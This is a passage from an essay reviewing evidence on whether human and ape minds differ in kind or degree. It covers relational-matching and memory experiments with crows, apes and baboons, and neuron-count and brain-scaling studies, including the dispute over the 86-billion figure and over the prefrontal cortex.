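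Later results show that symbols are not necessary. In a 2003 study by Jennifer Vonk, three orangutans and a gorilla passed a two-item version with no symbol training. *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015) reported the same result for two hooded crows. The crows had first learned to match single items by colour and shape, and groups of items by number. They then saw cards showing pairs of items, with each card covering a cup that might contain mealworms.

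The experiment had three phases, for size, shape and colour. Each session had 48 trials. On 36, one choice physically matched the sample in the relevant respect, and the crow got food only for choosing it. On the other 12, the test trials, neither choice physically matched the sample. The crow got food whichever it picked, so it could not learn the answer from these trials. In the first sessions of the three phases, one crow made the relational choice on 27 of 36 test trials and the other on 29. Over all eight sessions of each phase, they averaged about 69 and 75 percent.

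The rewarded trials could have helped the crows, since the correct choice there was also a relational match, but they can't have needed much help, because they got 9 and 11 of 12 test trials right in the first session with pairs. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues report in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that amazon parrots also pass relational matching tests without training on them. A later review by Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, suggests that success may depend on what kind of ordinary matching an animal has practised.

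Crows and parrots are only distantly related to primates, so their success suggests that relational matching probably isn't what separates humans from chimpanzees. Their success doesn't refute Penn and colleagues, who think the birds could be judging how varied the items in each display are. Smirnova and colleagues accept that crows may not process the displays as humans do. If an animal can pass the test without reasoning about roles, evidence of that reasoning has to come from other tasks.

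### Analogies, models and ordered lists

Experimenters reported in 1981 that Sarah also solved both geometric and functional analogies. One geometric analogy matched a large and a small blue triangle with a large and a small yellow crescent. A functional one matched a padlock and key with a tin can and can opener.

A 2001 follow-up on the geometric problems found that Sarah was counting differences. She treated a pair that differed in colour and shape as equivalent to one that differed in size and fill, because each had two changes. A person would normally say the changes were of different kinds. Thompson and Flemming still call this an analogy, because Sarah matched a number derived from one pair with one derived from another, but Penn and colleagues don't, because she ignored what had changed. No one has repeated the functional result with Sarah or any other animal, and Sarah already knew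 the objects well.

Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could use a scale model. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature soda can in a model one-seventh the size of a real room or enclosure, then searched the full-sized space for a real can. Six did better than chance. When the hiding places looked alike and differed only in position, two of the seven did better than chance. The four positions never changed, so those two may have learned a separate association for each. Normal children can reason about the relation between a model and a room by age three.

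Crows provide better evidence against the idea that animals do well on the ordered-list task just by relying on past rewards, without a mental list. Olga Lazareva and colleagues trained eight crows on a list of five cards, A to E, with a coloured circle appearing under each card after the choice. For some crows the circles shrank steadily from A to E, and for the others they were all the same size. Every crow then got a lot of extra practice at choosing D over E, which should have made D more attractive than B if the birds were relying on past rewards. The crows that had seen shrinking circles still chose B over D, while the others chose at random or preferred D.

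Penn and colleagues accept that the first group of crows had probably formed some ordered mental representation. They deny that the crows understood why "larger than" carries over from one pair to the next and "next to" does not. The distinction is fair, but most people who use this logic every day could not state it either. To establish that the crows don't understand it, an experiment would have to show them applying it to relations where it doesn't hold.

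### Counting the trials

Simpler tasks let researchers compare how quickly species learn the same thing. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. The objects change, so the animal must learn the general rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi collect figures from experiments in the 1960s. Cats and raccoons were still performing at chance after 4,800 trials. Monkeys reached 90 percent accuracy after 3,508 trials and chimpanzees after 2,208. Children aged three to five needed an average of 203, and six-year-olds 96.

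Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the younger children's total as a fifth of the chimpanzees', but on these numbers it is about an eleventh. The animals and the children learned the same rule. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a special ability for tasks with odd wooden blocks, so the task is useful evidence of a broad advantage in learning. But the children had years of experience with games and with puzzles set by adults, and trial counts can't separate the effect of that experience from faster learning.

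Humans also learn sequence tasks in far fewer trials than rats or macaques. In 2017, Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues analysed 108 experiments on 14 species. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite examples from this work in which rats needed thousands of trials to tell two three-item sequences apart with better than 50 percent accuracy, while humans were nearly perfect after 10 trials. In a separate task with sequences of tones, humans took 30 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and macaques took 400.

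People may do well on such tasks by naming the items to themselves. The Corsi tapping task makes this harder, because the items are locations that the subject must touch in the order they appeared. When Joël Fagot and Carlo De Lillo gave it to baboons and humans in 2011, the baboons were consistently above chance only for sequences of three or four locations, while the humans managed six. The humans also seemed to group nearby locations together, a strategy the baboons did not show, so part of their advantage may have come from organising the locations better.

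Chimpanzees did much better at remembering numerals. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught them to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In a test they reported in 2007, the numerals appeared for less than a second before blank squares replaced them. With six numerals, the chimpanzees averaged 65 percent and humans 80 percent. With five, most chimpanzees were within the human range, and a young male named Ayumu outscored university students at the shortest exposure.

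Ayumu's result became famous as a case of an ape with a better memory than people, but people matched him when Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later gave them extended practice. The chimpanzees in the original experiment had practised for a year, over about 10,000 trials, while the students had hardly practised at all. The experiment still rules out any simple claim that chimpanzees have poor memories. But chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, compared with twelve for humans, in a game where players turn over two cards at a time to find matching pairs. That game requires players to remember what each card was and where, and to update this over many turns.

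### A battery for apes and toddlers

A single task can happen to favor one species. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reduced this risk in 2007 by giving the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding a gesture that showed where food was.

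On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68 percent of the time, and orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, children were right about 74 percent of the time, and chimpanzees and orangutans between 33 and 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills that let them learn everything else from their culture. Children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, which suggests that humans are not simply better at every kind of thinking from birth.

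The children's age limits this conclusion. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite Premack's view that an ape can do whatever a child can until the child is about three. A battery for two-year-olds could therefore miss general abilities that develop later, including the relational matching that most children can't do until they are six. The results show that children lead on social tasks early, but not that humans and chimpanzees remain similar in physical abilities. By the age of four or five, children do much better than chimpanzees on some physical problems.

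### Changing beliefs and pretending

More recent work has tested abilities closer to reflection. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf, Emily Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a choice between two containers, one of which held food. A chimpanzee might hear something rattle in one container (weak evidence) and choose it, then see food in the other (strong evidence) and get a chance to switch. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger than the old and to stay when it was weaker, so they were not just following the latest clue.

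The chimpanzees also responded to evidence about evidence. If a chimpanzee learned that a stone could have made the rattle, it became less likely to stick with the container that had rattled. This result bears most directly on Penn and colleagues' view, because the chimpanzee has to connect one clue with another clue's reliability. They could reply that it had only learned that stones rattle, and that it never represented the relation between the two clues as such. But even then, the chimpanzee would have to be fairly sophisticated, able to remember what a belief was based on and drop the belief when that basis turned out to be bad.

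Penn and colleagues begin their article by listing things that only humans do, including imagining impossible scenarios. In a study published in 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested something close to this with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, then pretended to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup about two times in three. He did about as well with pretend grapes. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he was probably not just confused about what the cups contained.

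Kanzi seems to have followed an imaginary object while knowing that it wasn't there, and any claim that only humans can do this now has to account for his results. He might have done part of it by learning from real drinks to avoid whichever cup someone had just emptied. He was also a single animal with an unusual upbringing, and he died in 2025. We can't tell from the experiment whether other bonobos pretend, or whether his training gave him the ability or only a way to show it.

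### Whether the comparisons are fair

In 1917 the psychologist Karl Marbe investigated Basso, a chimpanzee who appeared to do arithmetic by choosing numbered cards. Her trainer thought she was reading his mind. When Marbe asked him to think of wrong answers, Basso gave those answers. Further tests showed that she was choosing whichever card the trainer looked at, which he did without realizing it.

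The crow experiment guarded against such cues by placing an opaque screen between the bird and the experimenter. In video of the 2007 battery, the experimenters are in full view, and a critic has argued that their expectations, or their better rapport with children, could explain all the differences. This worry is reasonable for the social tasks but less so for the physical tasks, because children who were good at picking up hints should have beaten the chimpanzees there too, and they did not.

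The social tasks raise a further problem, because every demonstrator was human. The apes also lived in sanctuaries, where many had arrived as orphans, while the children came from ordinary homes. An ape's poor score could reflect its early life or the difficulty of learning from a demonstrator of another species, as well as its abilities.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing a child and a bonobo who had similar experience of language. Both learned to use a keyboard of symbols and heard spoken English. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 meaningful units, such as words and word endings, to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. One subject of each species is too few to estimate the gap precisely, but their similar experience makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to a lack of exposure. The bonobo's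 plateau is not necessarily a limit for all apes. In another project, chimpanzees that grew up in homelike conditions and learned signs kept expanding their vocabulary and phrases over five years, although more slowly than children do.

Motivation and materials can distort a comparison even when the experimenter is careful. Colombo and Scarf quote the psychologist Jeff Bitterman, who warned in 1965 that species may differ in how hungry they are, how much they like the reward, and how well they can see the stimuli or make the required movement. Nobody can list every such factor, so nobody can exclude them all. Experimenters can at least avoid scoring boredom as an error. In the crow study, a bird that made no choice within two minutes got a break and a second chance, and if it still made none, the session ended with no error recorded.

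Humans have the advantage of instructions in most studies, and even children who receive none are used to adults asking them to find the pattern. Performance depends heavily on knowing what the task is. Some university students failed to discover a same-different rule in 48 trials, even though they understand the concept of sameness. Some of the animals that fail similar tests probably also understand more than their scores suggest.

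None of these problems affects every study in the same way, though. The human advantage appears with wooden blocks, tones, locations and cards, with and without food rewards, and in studies by researchers who disagree about what it means. Better methods have often raised animals' scores, but apes still don't come close to older children in how fast they learn or how much they can combine.

### Speed, depth and transfer

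Apes succeed at the simple version of almost every task proposed as uniquely human, but they tend to fall behind as the number of parts increases. In a 2012 puzzle-box study by Lewis Dean and colleagues, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third. The bonobo in the language comparison understood that "Put some water in the coke" and "Put some coke in the water" were different requests. He had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which expresses a simpler idea but has more items to remember.

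Humans and other animals also differ greatly in how widely they apply what they learn. Chimpanzees and rooks can learn to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap, and can then handle a similar tube, but they don't do well with one that works on the same principle and looks quite different. Children of four or five soon apply what they have learned to tubes that experimenters have rotated or rearranged.

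Baboons are an extreme case. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair taught them to judge whether two objects were physically the same and, separately, to sort objects into food and non-food. The baboons then had to combine these skills by treating any two foods as the same, and a food and a non-food as different. A person who had learned both skills would probably need only a few examples. The baboons needed an average of 14,576 further trials to reach 80 percent correct with new pairs. Their eventual success suggests that the task was not beyond them, but it is hard to believe that they began with a general idea of sameness and only had to apply it.

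If a difference in kind means a missing mechanism, as Macphail proposed, the evidence counts strongly against the claim that apes lack causal, social or relational reasoning. It doesn't show that they reason about roles, because most of their successes could have a simpler explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the whole pattern to a difference in how much information humans and apes can handle, while Penn and colleagues think apes lack the means to represent roles.

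Penn and colleagues' position is milder than their title suggests. They write that "all similarities and differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree", and by a discontinuity they mean a wide gap between the abilities of humans and all other living species. Edward Wasserman, one of the psychologists behind the baboon and crow studies, asks in his commentary how they can argue for a difference in kind while also saying that human and animal minds differ in the degree to which they approximate a system of symbols. The wide gap is well supported, but Penn and colleagues also claim that other species lack a mechanism that humans have, and Wasserman complains that they had not said what behaviour would refute this. They responded by proposing an extensive set of non-verbal experiments.

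If an ape learned a rule about roles with one set of objects and immediately applied it to very different ones, that would be strong evidence against the view that apes can't reason about roles. Failure would be much weaker evidence for that view, because an animal that needs thousands of trials to learn a rule may fail only because the experiment ended too soon.

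## Neuron counts and the scaled-up primate brain

Behavioural tests leave it uncertain whether apes lack a mechanism that humans have or only have less of something both species share. Anatomy offers separate evidence. If human intelligence depended on a large new brain part, or on an unprecedented way of packing neurons together, a count of brain cells ought to show it, but for a long time nobody had made one. Textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, and in 2007 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally asked senior colleagues about this figure. Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that most believed it had been settled long ago, but none could name an original source.

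### Two ways to count

The density of neurons varies so much across the brain that a count from a single piece of tissue gives a poor estimate of the total. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Lent addressed this problem with the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns each brain region into a uniform liquid. *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. A technician cuts out a region, such as the grey matter of one lobe, and grinds it in a detergent solution until the cells' outer membranes break and their nuclei float free. Constant stirring keeps the nuclei evenly spread. A dye makes them glow, and the technician counts the nuclei in several tiny samples under a microscope.

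Each brain cell has one nucleus, so multiplying the number of nuclei per millilitre by the volume of liquid gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then shows what share of the cells were neurons. For example, if a litre of liquid held 10 million nuclei per millilitre, the region had 10 billion cells. If 40 percent of the nuclei carried NeuN, 4 billion of those cells were neurons. A few types of neuron lack NeuN, including the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, but humans have only about 28 million Purkinje cells.

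The older method, stereology, leaves the tissue in slices and counts cells in small, systematically placed boxes within them. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, give figures that show how far the counters extrapolate. In one brain they sampled one slice in 200, a fifty-thousandth of each slice's area and 38 percent of its thickness, and found 325 neurons. Dividing by those fractions gives

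325 / (0.005 × 0.00002 × 0.38) ≈ 8.6 billion

and doubling this for two hemispheres gives their estimate of 17 billion neurons in the cerebrum, the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem. Stereology keeps the anatomy intact, so researchers can measure cell spacing and return to the same brain with new questions. Grinding is quicker and makes it practical to count whole brains from many species, but researchers can use the tissue only once. Walløe and colleagues, who work with slices, accept that the liquid method can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly.

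### How firm is 86 billion?

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) made the first direct count of the cells in whole human brains, in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*. They dissolved the brains of four Brazilian men who had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 without neurological disease. The brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and almost exactly as many other cells. About 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, the dense structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement and contributes to thought. The cerebral cortex had 16 billion, or 19 percent of the neurons, although it makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass. The rest of the brain had fewer than 1 billion.

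The mathematician Alain Goriely has challenged the figure of 86 billion neurons. His *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) reconstructs the four totals behind it as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The standard error of their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, 8.1/√4, or about 4 billion. For a sample of four, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the sample average, so the average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

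Goriely found only one other whole-brain count, which Lent's group made in 2013 with the same method. The five women in that study, aged 71 to 84, averaged 67.3 billion neurons (confidence interval 61.5 to 73.1 billion). The two groups differed in sex, age and average brain weight, but Goriely finds no convincing explanation for the discrepancy. Within the second group, brain weight was a poor predictor of neuron count. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion.

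In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defends the estimate, stresses how hard post-mortem research on human brains is, and advises scientists to use such numbers with caution. Goriely is right about the statistics, because nine brains from two small groups cannot establish an average for humanity, and "60 to 100 billion" would be a fairer summary than 86. The dispute matters less for a comparison with chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel and Jon Kaas predict that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons. If that is right, humans have at least twice as many at the bottom of Goriely's range and about three and a half times as many at the top.

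The number of neurons in the cortex is less certain. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues dissolved cortical tissue from 43 healthy adults and found an average of 10.2 billion. An earlier stereological study of 94 Danes found about 19 billion in women and 23 billion in men. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports individual totals of 7.2 to 14.4 billion in the first study and 14.7 to 32 billion in the second, so the ranges don't overlap. The 43 brains were missing part of the temporal lobe, but the missing part can hardly have held half of the cortex's neurons. The method or laboratory evidently affects the count a great deal, so a comparison between species is much more reliable when the same people counted both in the same way.

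### The scaling rules

A scaling rule relates the mass of a brain, or of one of its parts, to the number of neurons in it. *All brains are made of this* gives the general form as

M = kN^α

where M is mass, N is the number of neurons, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from a group of related species. The exponent α does most of the work. If it is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. If it is more than 1, mass grows faster than the number of neurons, so each neuron takes up more room in a larger brain.

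Herculano-Houzel gives the exponent relating brain mass to number of neurons as 1.550 for rodents and 1.056 for primates other than humans. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore corresponds to a brain about 35 times as heavy in rodents but only about 11 times as heavy in these primates.

Two South American animals show what this means for a brain of human complexity. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A rodent with 86 billion would have 54 times as many, and by the rodent rule its brain would weigh

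75 g × (86/1.6)^1.550 ≈ 36 kg

which is close to Herculano-Houzel's own figure of 35 kilograms and about four times the weight of the heaviest whale brain. The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara, at 52 grams, but more than twice as many neurons, 3.7 billion. Scaling it up by the primate rule gives

52 g × (86/3.7)^1.056 ≈ 1.4 kg

The four human brains weighed 1.5 kilograms on average. Scaling up the capuchin's brain to the human number of neurons, using the rule for monkeys, predicts that weight to within about 5 percent.

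*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) explains the difference by comparing a brain to a bowl of peaches. Fewer peaches fit in the bowl if they are larger, so counting the stones reveals their average size. When rodents evolve more neurons, the average neuron, including its branches, also gets larger, whereas in primates it stays about the same size. Across 41 species, cortical mass increased with the number of neurons raised to a power of about 1.1 in primates and about 1.7 in all the other groups, including rodents, elephant shrews and antelopes. Humans therefore share with monkeys and apes an inherited ability to add cortical neurons without making them much larger.

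### Remarkable but not extraordinary

Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) calls the human brain "remarkable, yet not extraordinary". She uses "extraordinary" to mean an outlier that breaks the rules other species follow. The scaling rule for primates predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, and researchers counted 86 billion in the human brain. A rodent brain of that size would have about 12 billion. She considers the human brain remarkable because it is the largest primate brain, which gives it an enormous number of neurons without any special design.

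The human brain's energy use is also in line with its number of neurons. In the rodents and primates for which data exist, the brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, so a human brain with 86 billion should need about 516. That is a quarter of a person's daily energy use. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking let human ancestors meet this need by making food quicker to eat and increasing the energy they got from it.

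The human brain fits the rules less well by region than in total. For a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, the rules predict 25 billion neurons in the cortex and 61 billion in the cerebellum. Humans have 16 billion and 69 billion, so the totals agree partly because the surplus in the cerebellum offsets the shortfall in the cortex. The human cortex is also lighter than predicted, but even at its actual weight the rule predicts about 22 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel describes the cortex as slightly below expectations, which understates a gap of more than a quarter. The stereological counts of 19 to 23 billion would narrow or close it, and the recent count of 10 billion would double it.

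The five women's brains fit the primate rule less well than the men's. At their average weight of 1,291 grams, the rule predicts about 81 billion neurons, but they had 67 billion. This is still six times what the rodent rule predicts, so the broad conclusion holds. If humans depart from the primate pattern at all, they seem to have slightly fewer neurons for their brain size.

A more serious gap is that the figures for the animals that matter most here, 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, are predictions from the scaling rule, not full counts. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas did count cells in the cerebellum of several orangutans and a gorilla, and the brain sizes they calculated from those counts matched the real ones. The match is good evidence that great apes follow the same rule, but cerebellar counts would not reveal an unusual distribution of neurons within the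 ape cortex.

### Which number tracks intelligence?

The traditional explanation for human intelligence was brain size relative to body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans have an EQ of 7 to 8 compared with mammals in general, and about 3 compared with other primates. The theory is that a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain to run it, and the rest is available for thinking.

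Capuchins are a problem for this theory because they have a much higher EQ than gorillas but do worse in comparisons of primate cognition. EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain size. In Herculano-Houzel's sample of primates, which left out the great apes, the human brain was only 10 percent larger than expected. She concludes that gorillas and orangutans may have unusually large bodies for their brains, and that the human brain-to-body ratio looks odd mainly because people compare themselves with those apes.

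A 2007 analysis by Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability among non-human primates. But it fails as a predictor between different groups of animals, since a cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's, roughly 400 grams. Neuron counts help to explain such cases. The capuchin, for example, has about four times as many cortical neurons as the capybara, despite its smaller brain.

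| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) | no direct count |
| Gorilla | about 500 g | 33 billion (predicted) | no direct count |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion (disputed) | 10 to 23 billion, by study |
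| African elephant | about three times human | 257 billion | under 6 billion |
| Harbour porpoise | 413 g | no count | 15 billion (slices) |
| Minke whale | about 2,100 g | no count given | 13 billion (slices) or 3.2 billion (liquid) |

The total number of neurons fails as a general measure of intelligence because elephants have more than humans. In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would turn out to have more neurons than any other animal. A year later, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the demands of the animal's senses and movements, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex. These figures fit well with the hypothesis that replaced the prediction,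 that the number of cortical neurons matters rather than the total.

It is less clear that neuron counts set humans apart from whales and porpoises. Stereological counts gave the minke whale about 13 billion neurons in its neocortex, which is most of the cortex in mammals, and the harbour porpoise 15 billion. The porpoise figure falls within the human range by the same method, since the lowest count among the 94 Danes was 14.7 billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), by Kamilla Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, reports only 3.2 billion cortical neurons in one adult male, counted after dissolving its brain. If the lower figure is right and other whales are similar, humans have far more cortical neurons than whales do. But one whale isn't enough to resolve a fourfold difference between methods, particularly when results from the same two methods differ by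 a factor of two for humans.

Brain weight is a poor guide to cognitive ability across distantly related groups. Crows pass relational matching tests with brains that weigh a small fraction of a cow's. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has around 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. A capuchin's cortex has about as many. This supports counting neurons over weighing brains, although the bird pallium is laid out differently from the mammalian cortex. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, warn that species such as corvids and whales may have reached similar abilities by separate anatomical routes.

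The number of neurons in the cortex or its equivalent has the fewest glaring exceptions of the available measures, but many of the comparisons behind it rest on general impressions of which animals are clever. Herculano-Houzel herself calls the superiority of monkeys over cows and horses "anecdotally evident". Comparisons among primates can't distinguish well between neuron count and brain mass either, because primate brain mass increases almost in proportion to the number of neurons, so anything that correlates with one will correlate with the other.

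*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, from December 2025, argues that the evidence that raw neuron counts have an exceptionally strong influence on cognition remains ambiguous, even for primates. If more neurons improve cognition, the effect should also appear within a species. Researchers have reported it in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but a study of laboratory mice did not find it. In humans, indirect measures suggest a moderate effect that differs between the sexes. Failure to find the effect within a species doesn't refute the comparison between species, where the differences are far larger, but it suggests that neuron counts leave out much of what makes brains differ.

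### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

Even if the human brain has an ordinary number of neurons for a primate brain of its size, evolution could have increased the share in the regions that matter most for thinking. The usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which is important for planning and self-control. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it covered 29 percent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys.

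*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (Gabi et al., 2016) used cell counts and found that the prefrontal region had about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates examined. By contrast, *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue et al., 2018) used brain scans and found that the region's share of cortical grey matter was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For the white matter underneath, which consists mostly of long-distance connections, the figures were 2.4 and 1.7.

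Much of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex begins. An earlier study from Herculano-Houzel's group, *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, counted as prefrontal all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. That boundary is easy to find in any species, and it gave the human prefrontal cortex 7.6 percent of cortical neurons. Donahue and colleagues drew their boundaries from the cell structure and function of each area, and concluded that the corpus callosum boundary leaves out a substantial part of the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. Walløe and colleagues subtract the motor cortex from the frontal lobe and call the rest prefrontal, which gives it about 6.5 billion neurons, or close to a third of the neocortex. That share is about four times the 7.6 percent estimate, though both are for humans.

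If the landmark cuts off more of the prefrontal cortex in humans than in monkeys, it would hide a real expansion. This makes the 2018 study the better guide to how much tissue is prefrontal. But that study didn't count neurons, and the two results are compatible if human prefrontal neurons are more spread out and better connected. *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, accepts both the disproportionate growth in tissue and the 8 percent figure for neurons.

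For the comparison with chimpanzees, the size of the disagreement matters more than which side is right. The human brain is about 3.3 times as large as a chimpanzee's. If grey matter grew in proportion and the prefrontal share then rose by a factor of 1.2, humans would have about four times as much prefrontal grey matter, and most of that increase would come from the larger brain. The difference in white matter is harder to dismiss. In scans of 46 individuals from 11 primate species, Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005) had already found that prefrontal white matter showed the largest relative difference between humans and the other primates (*Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*).

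### Wiring, development and genes

*A Brain for Speech* reviews evidence that the prefrontal cortex expanded together with other association areas, the regions in the parietal and temporal lobes that combine information from different senses and from memory. Areas that directly handle sensation and movement changed less. Magielse and colleagues report that the outer parts of the cerebellum, which exchange signals with the association areas, also seem to have grown substantially in great apes and humans. This would fit the surplus of cerebellar neurons in the 2009 count. The enlargement of this network is a change in proportions, and chimpanzees have every part of it too.

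Finer comparisons reveal differences that a cell count would miss. Walløe and colleagues cite a study of the frontal pole, the foremost tip of the cortex, which found that the horizontal spacing between neurons was 30 percent larger in humans than in chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and gibbons. Wider spacing leaves more room for branches and connections. Comparisons with mice show larger differences but are less relevant. *Of mice and men* reports that inhibitory cells make up 30 percent of neurons in the human cortex and 12 percent in the mouse, and that certain human neurons have many more branches. Without the same measurements in chimpanzees, we can't tell whether these features are unique to humans or shared with other apes or primates in general.

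Enlarging a brain changes its wiring, even without any new design. Herculano-Houzel found that as the primate cortex gains neurons, the number that send fibres through the white matter grows only as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. Three times as many neurons would mean about 2.5 times as many with long-distance connections, so a larger cortex relies more on local circuits. A human brain therefore cannot be a chimpanzee brain enlarged with every connection in proportion. Larger brains involve compromises, some of which may affect what they can do.

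Human brains also take longer to develop. At birth, a macaque's brain is 65 percent of its adult size, a chimpanzee's 41 percent and a human's about 30 percent, according to Walløe and colleagues. In *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013) emphasise the subplate, a temporary layer where growing nerve fibres pause and form provisional circuits before entering the cortex. Halfway through a human pregnancy, the subplate is about four times as thick as the developing cortex above it. It persists beneath the association areas until about six months after birth, when infants already interact with other people.

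Judaš and colleagues think this long period let social experience shape human circuits more than it could in apes. Two brains with similar cells could then work differently because more of one brain's connections formed while it was around talking adults. The proposal is plausible, but they note that no microscopic studies of cortical development before birth exist for any great ape. They can therefore show that the human subplate is more prominent than that of monkeys, but not that it differs from a chimpanzee's.

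*Length of the Neurogenic Period* argues that how long a fetus produces neurons largely determines how many end up in the upper layers of the cortex. Genes could control the number of neurons in several ways. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that evolution enlarged primate brains mainly by adding copies of DUF1220, a short stretch of protein-coding DNA, with more copies leading to more neurons. This remains a hypothesis, and a correlation between copy number and brain size across a few species would be weak support for it, since many other things also changed as those species evolved.

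Genetic evidence can make a difference in degree look like a difference in kind. Humans have some genes that no other living species has, including those that Yoo and colleagues list in connection with the frontal cortex. By Macphail's test, such a gene is a difference in kind, because it is a mechanism present in one species and absent in another. But if the gene only keeps the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer, the resulting brain has more neurons of the same types. Brain development would then differ in kind, while the minds could still differ only in degree. A new gene that altered how neurons connect would be better evidence of a new mental mechanism, though researchers would still have to show what the altered connections do.

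### What follows for a threshold

The scaling evidence is strong against theories that explain human intelligence by a large additional organ for reasoning or a neuron density unknown in other primates, since human brains have neither. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who appeal to the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains. Whatever separates the two species, evolution seems to have produced it by enlarging and adjusting an existing design.

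The neuron counts are far too coarse to rule out a small new structure in the human brain. The standard deviation among the four men was 8 billion neurons, so the counts would not reveal a structure with a billion neurons, nearly as many as a capuchin has in its entire cortex. Such a structure would also fit the scaling rule if its neurons were of normal size. Penn and colleagues' claim that only humans can represent roles could be true without an addition that large, since a change in how existing areas connect might be enough.

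A shared set of parts also doesn't imply that brains process information in the same way. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, observes that almost every brain structure and cell type in mice also exists in primates. If having the same parts were enough to show that two minds work alike, it would show this for mice and people, which almost nobody believes. Two computers with identical chips can run different programs, and a neuron count is closer to a count of transistors than to a description of the program. Herculano-Houzel thinks humans probably don't differ qualitatively from other animals, but she bases this on studies of animal behaviour, and her cell counts are compatible with either view.

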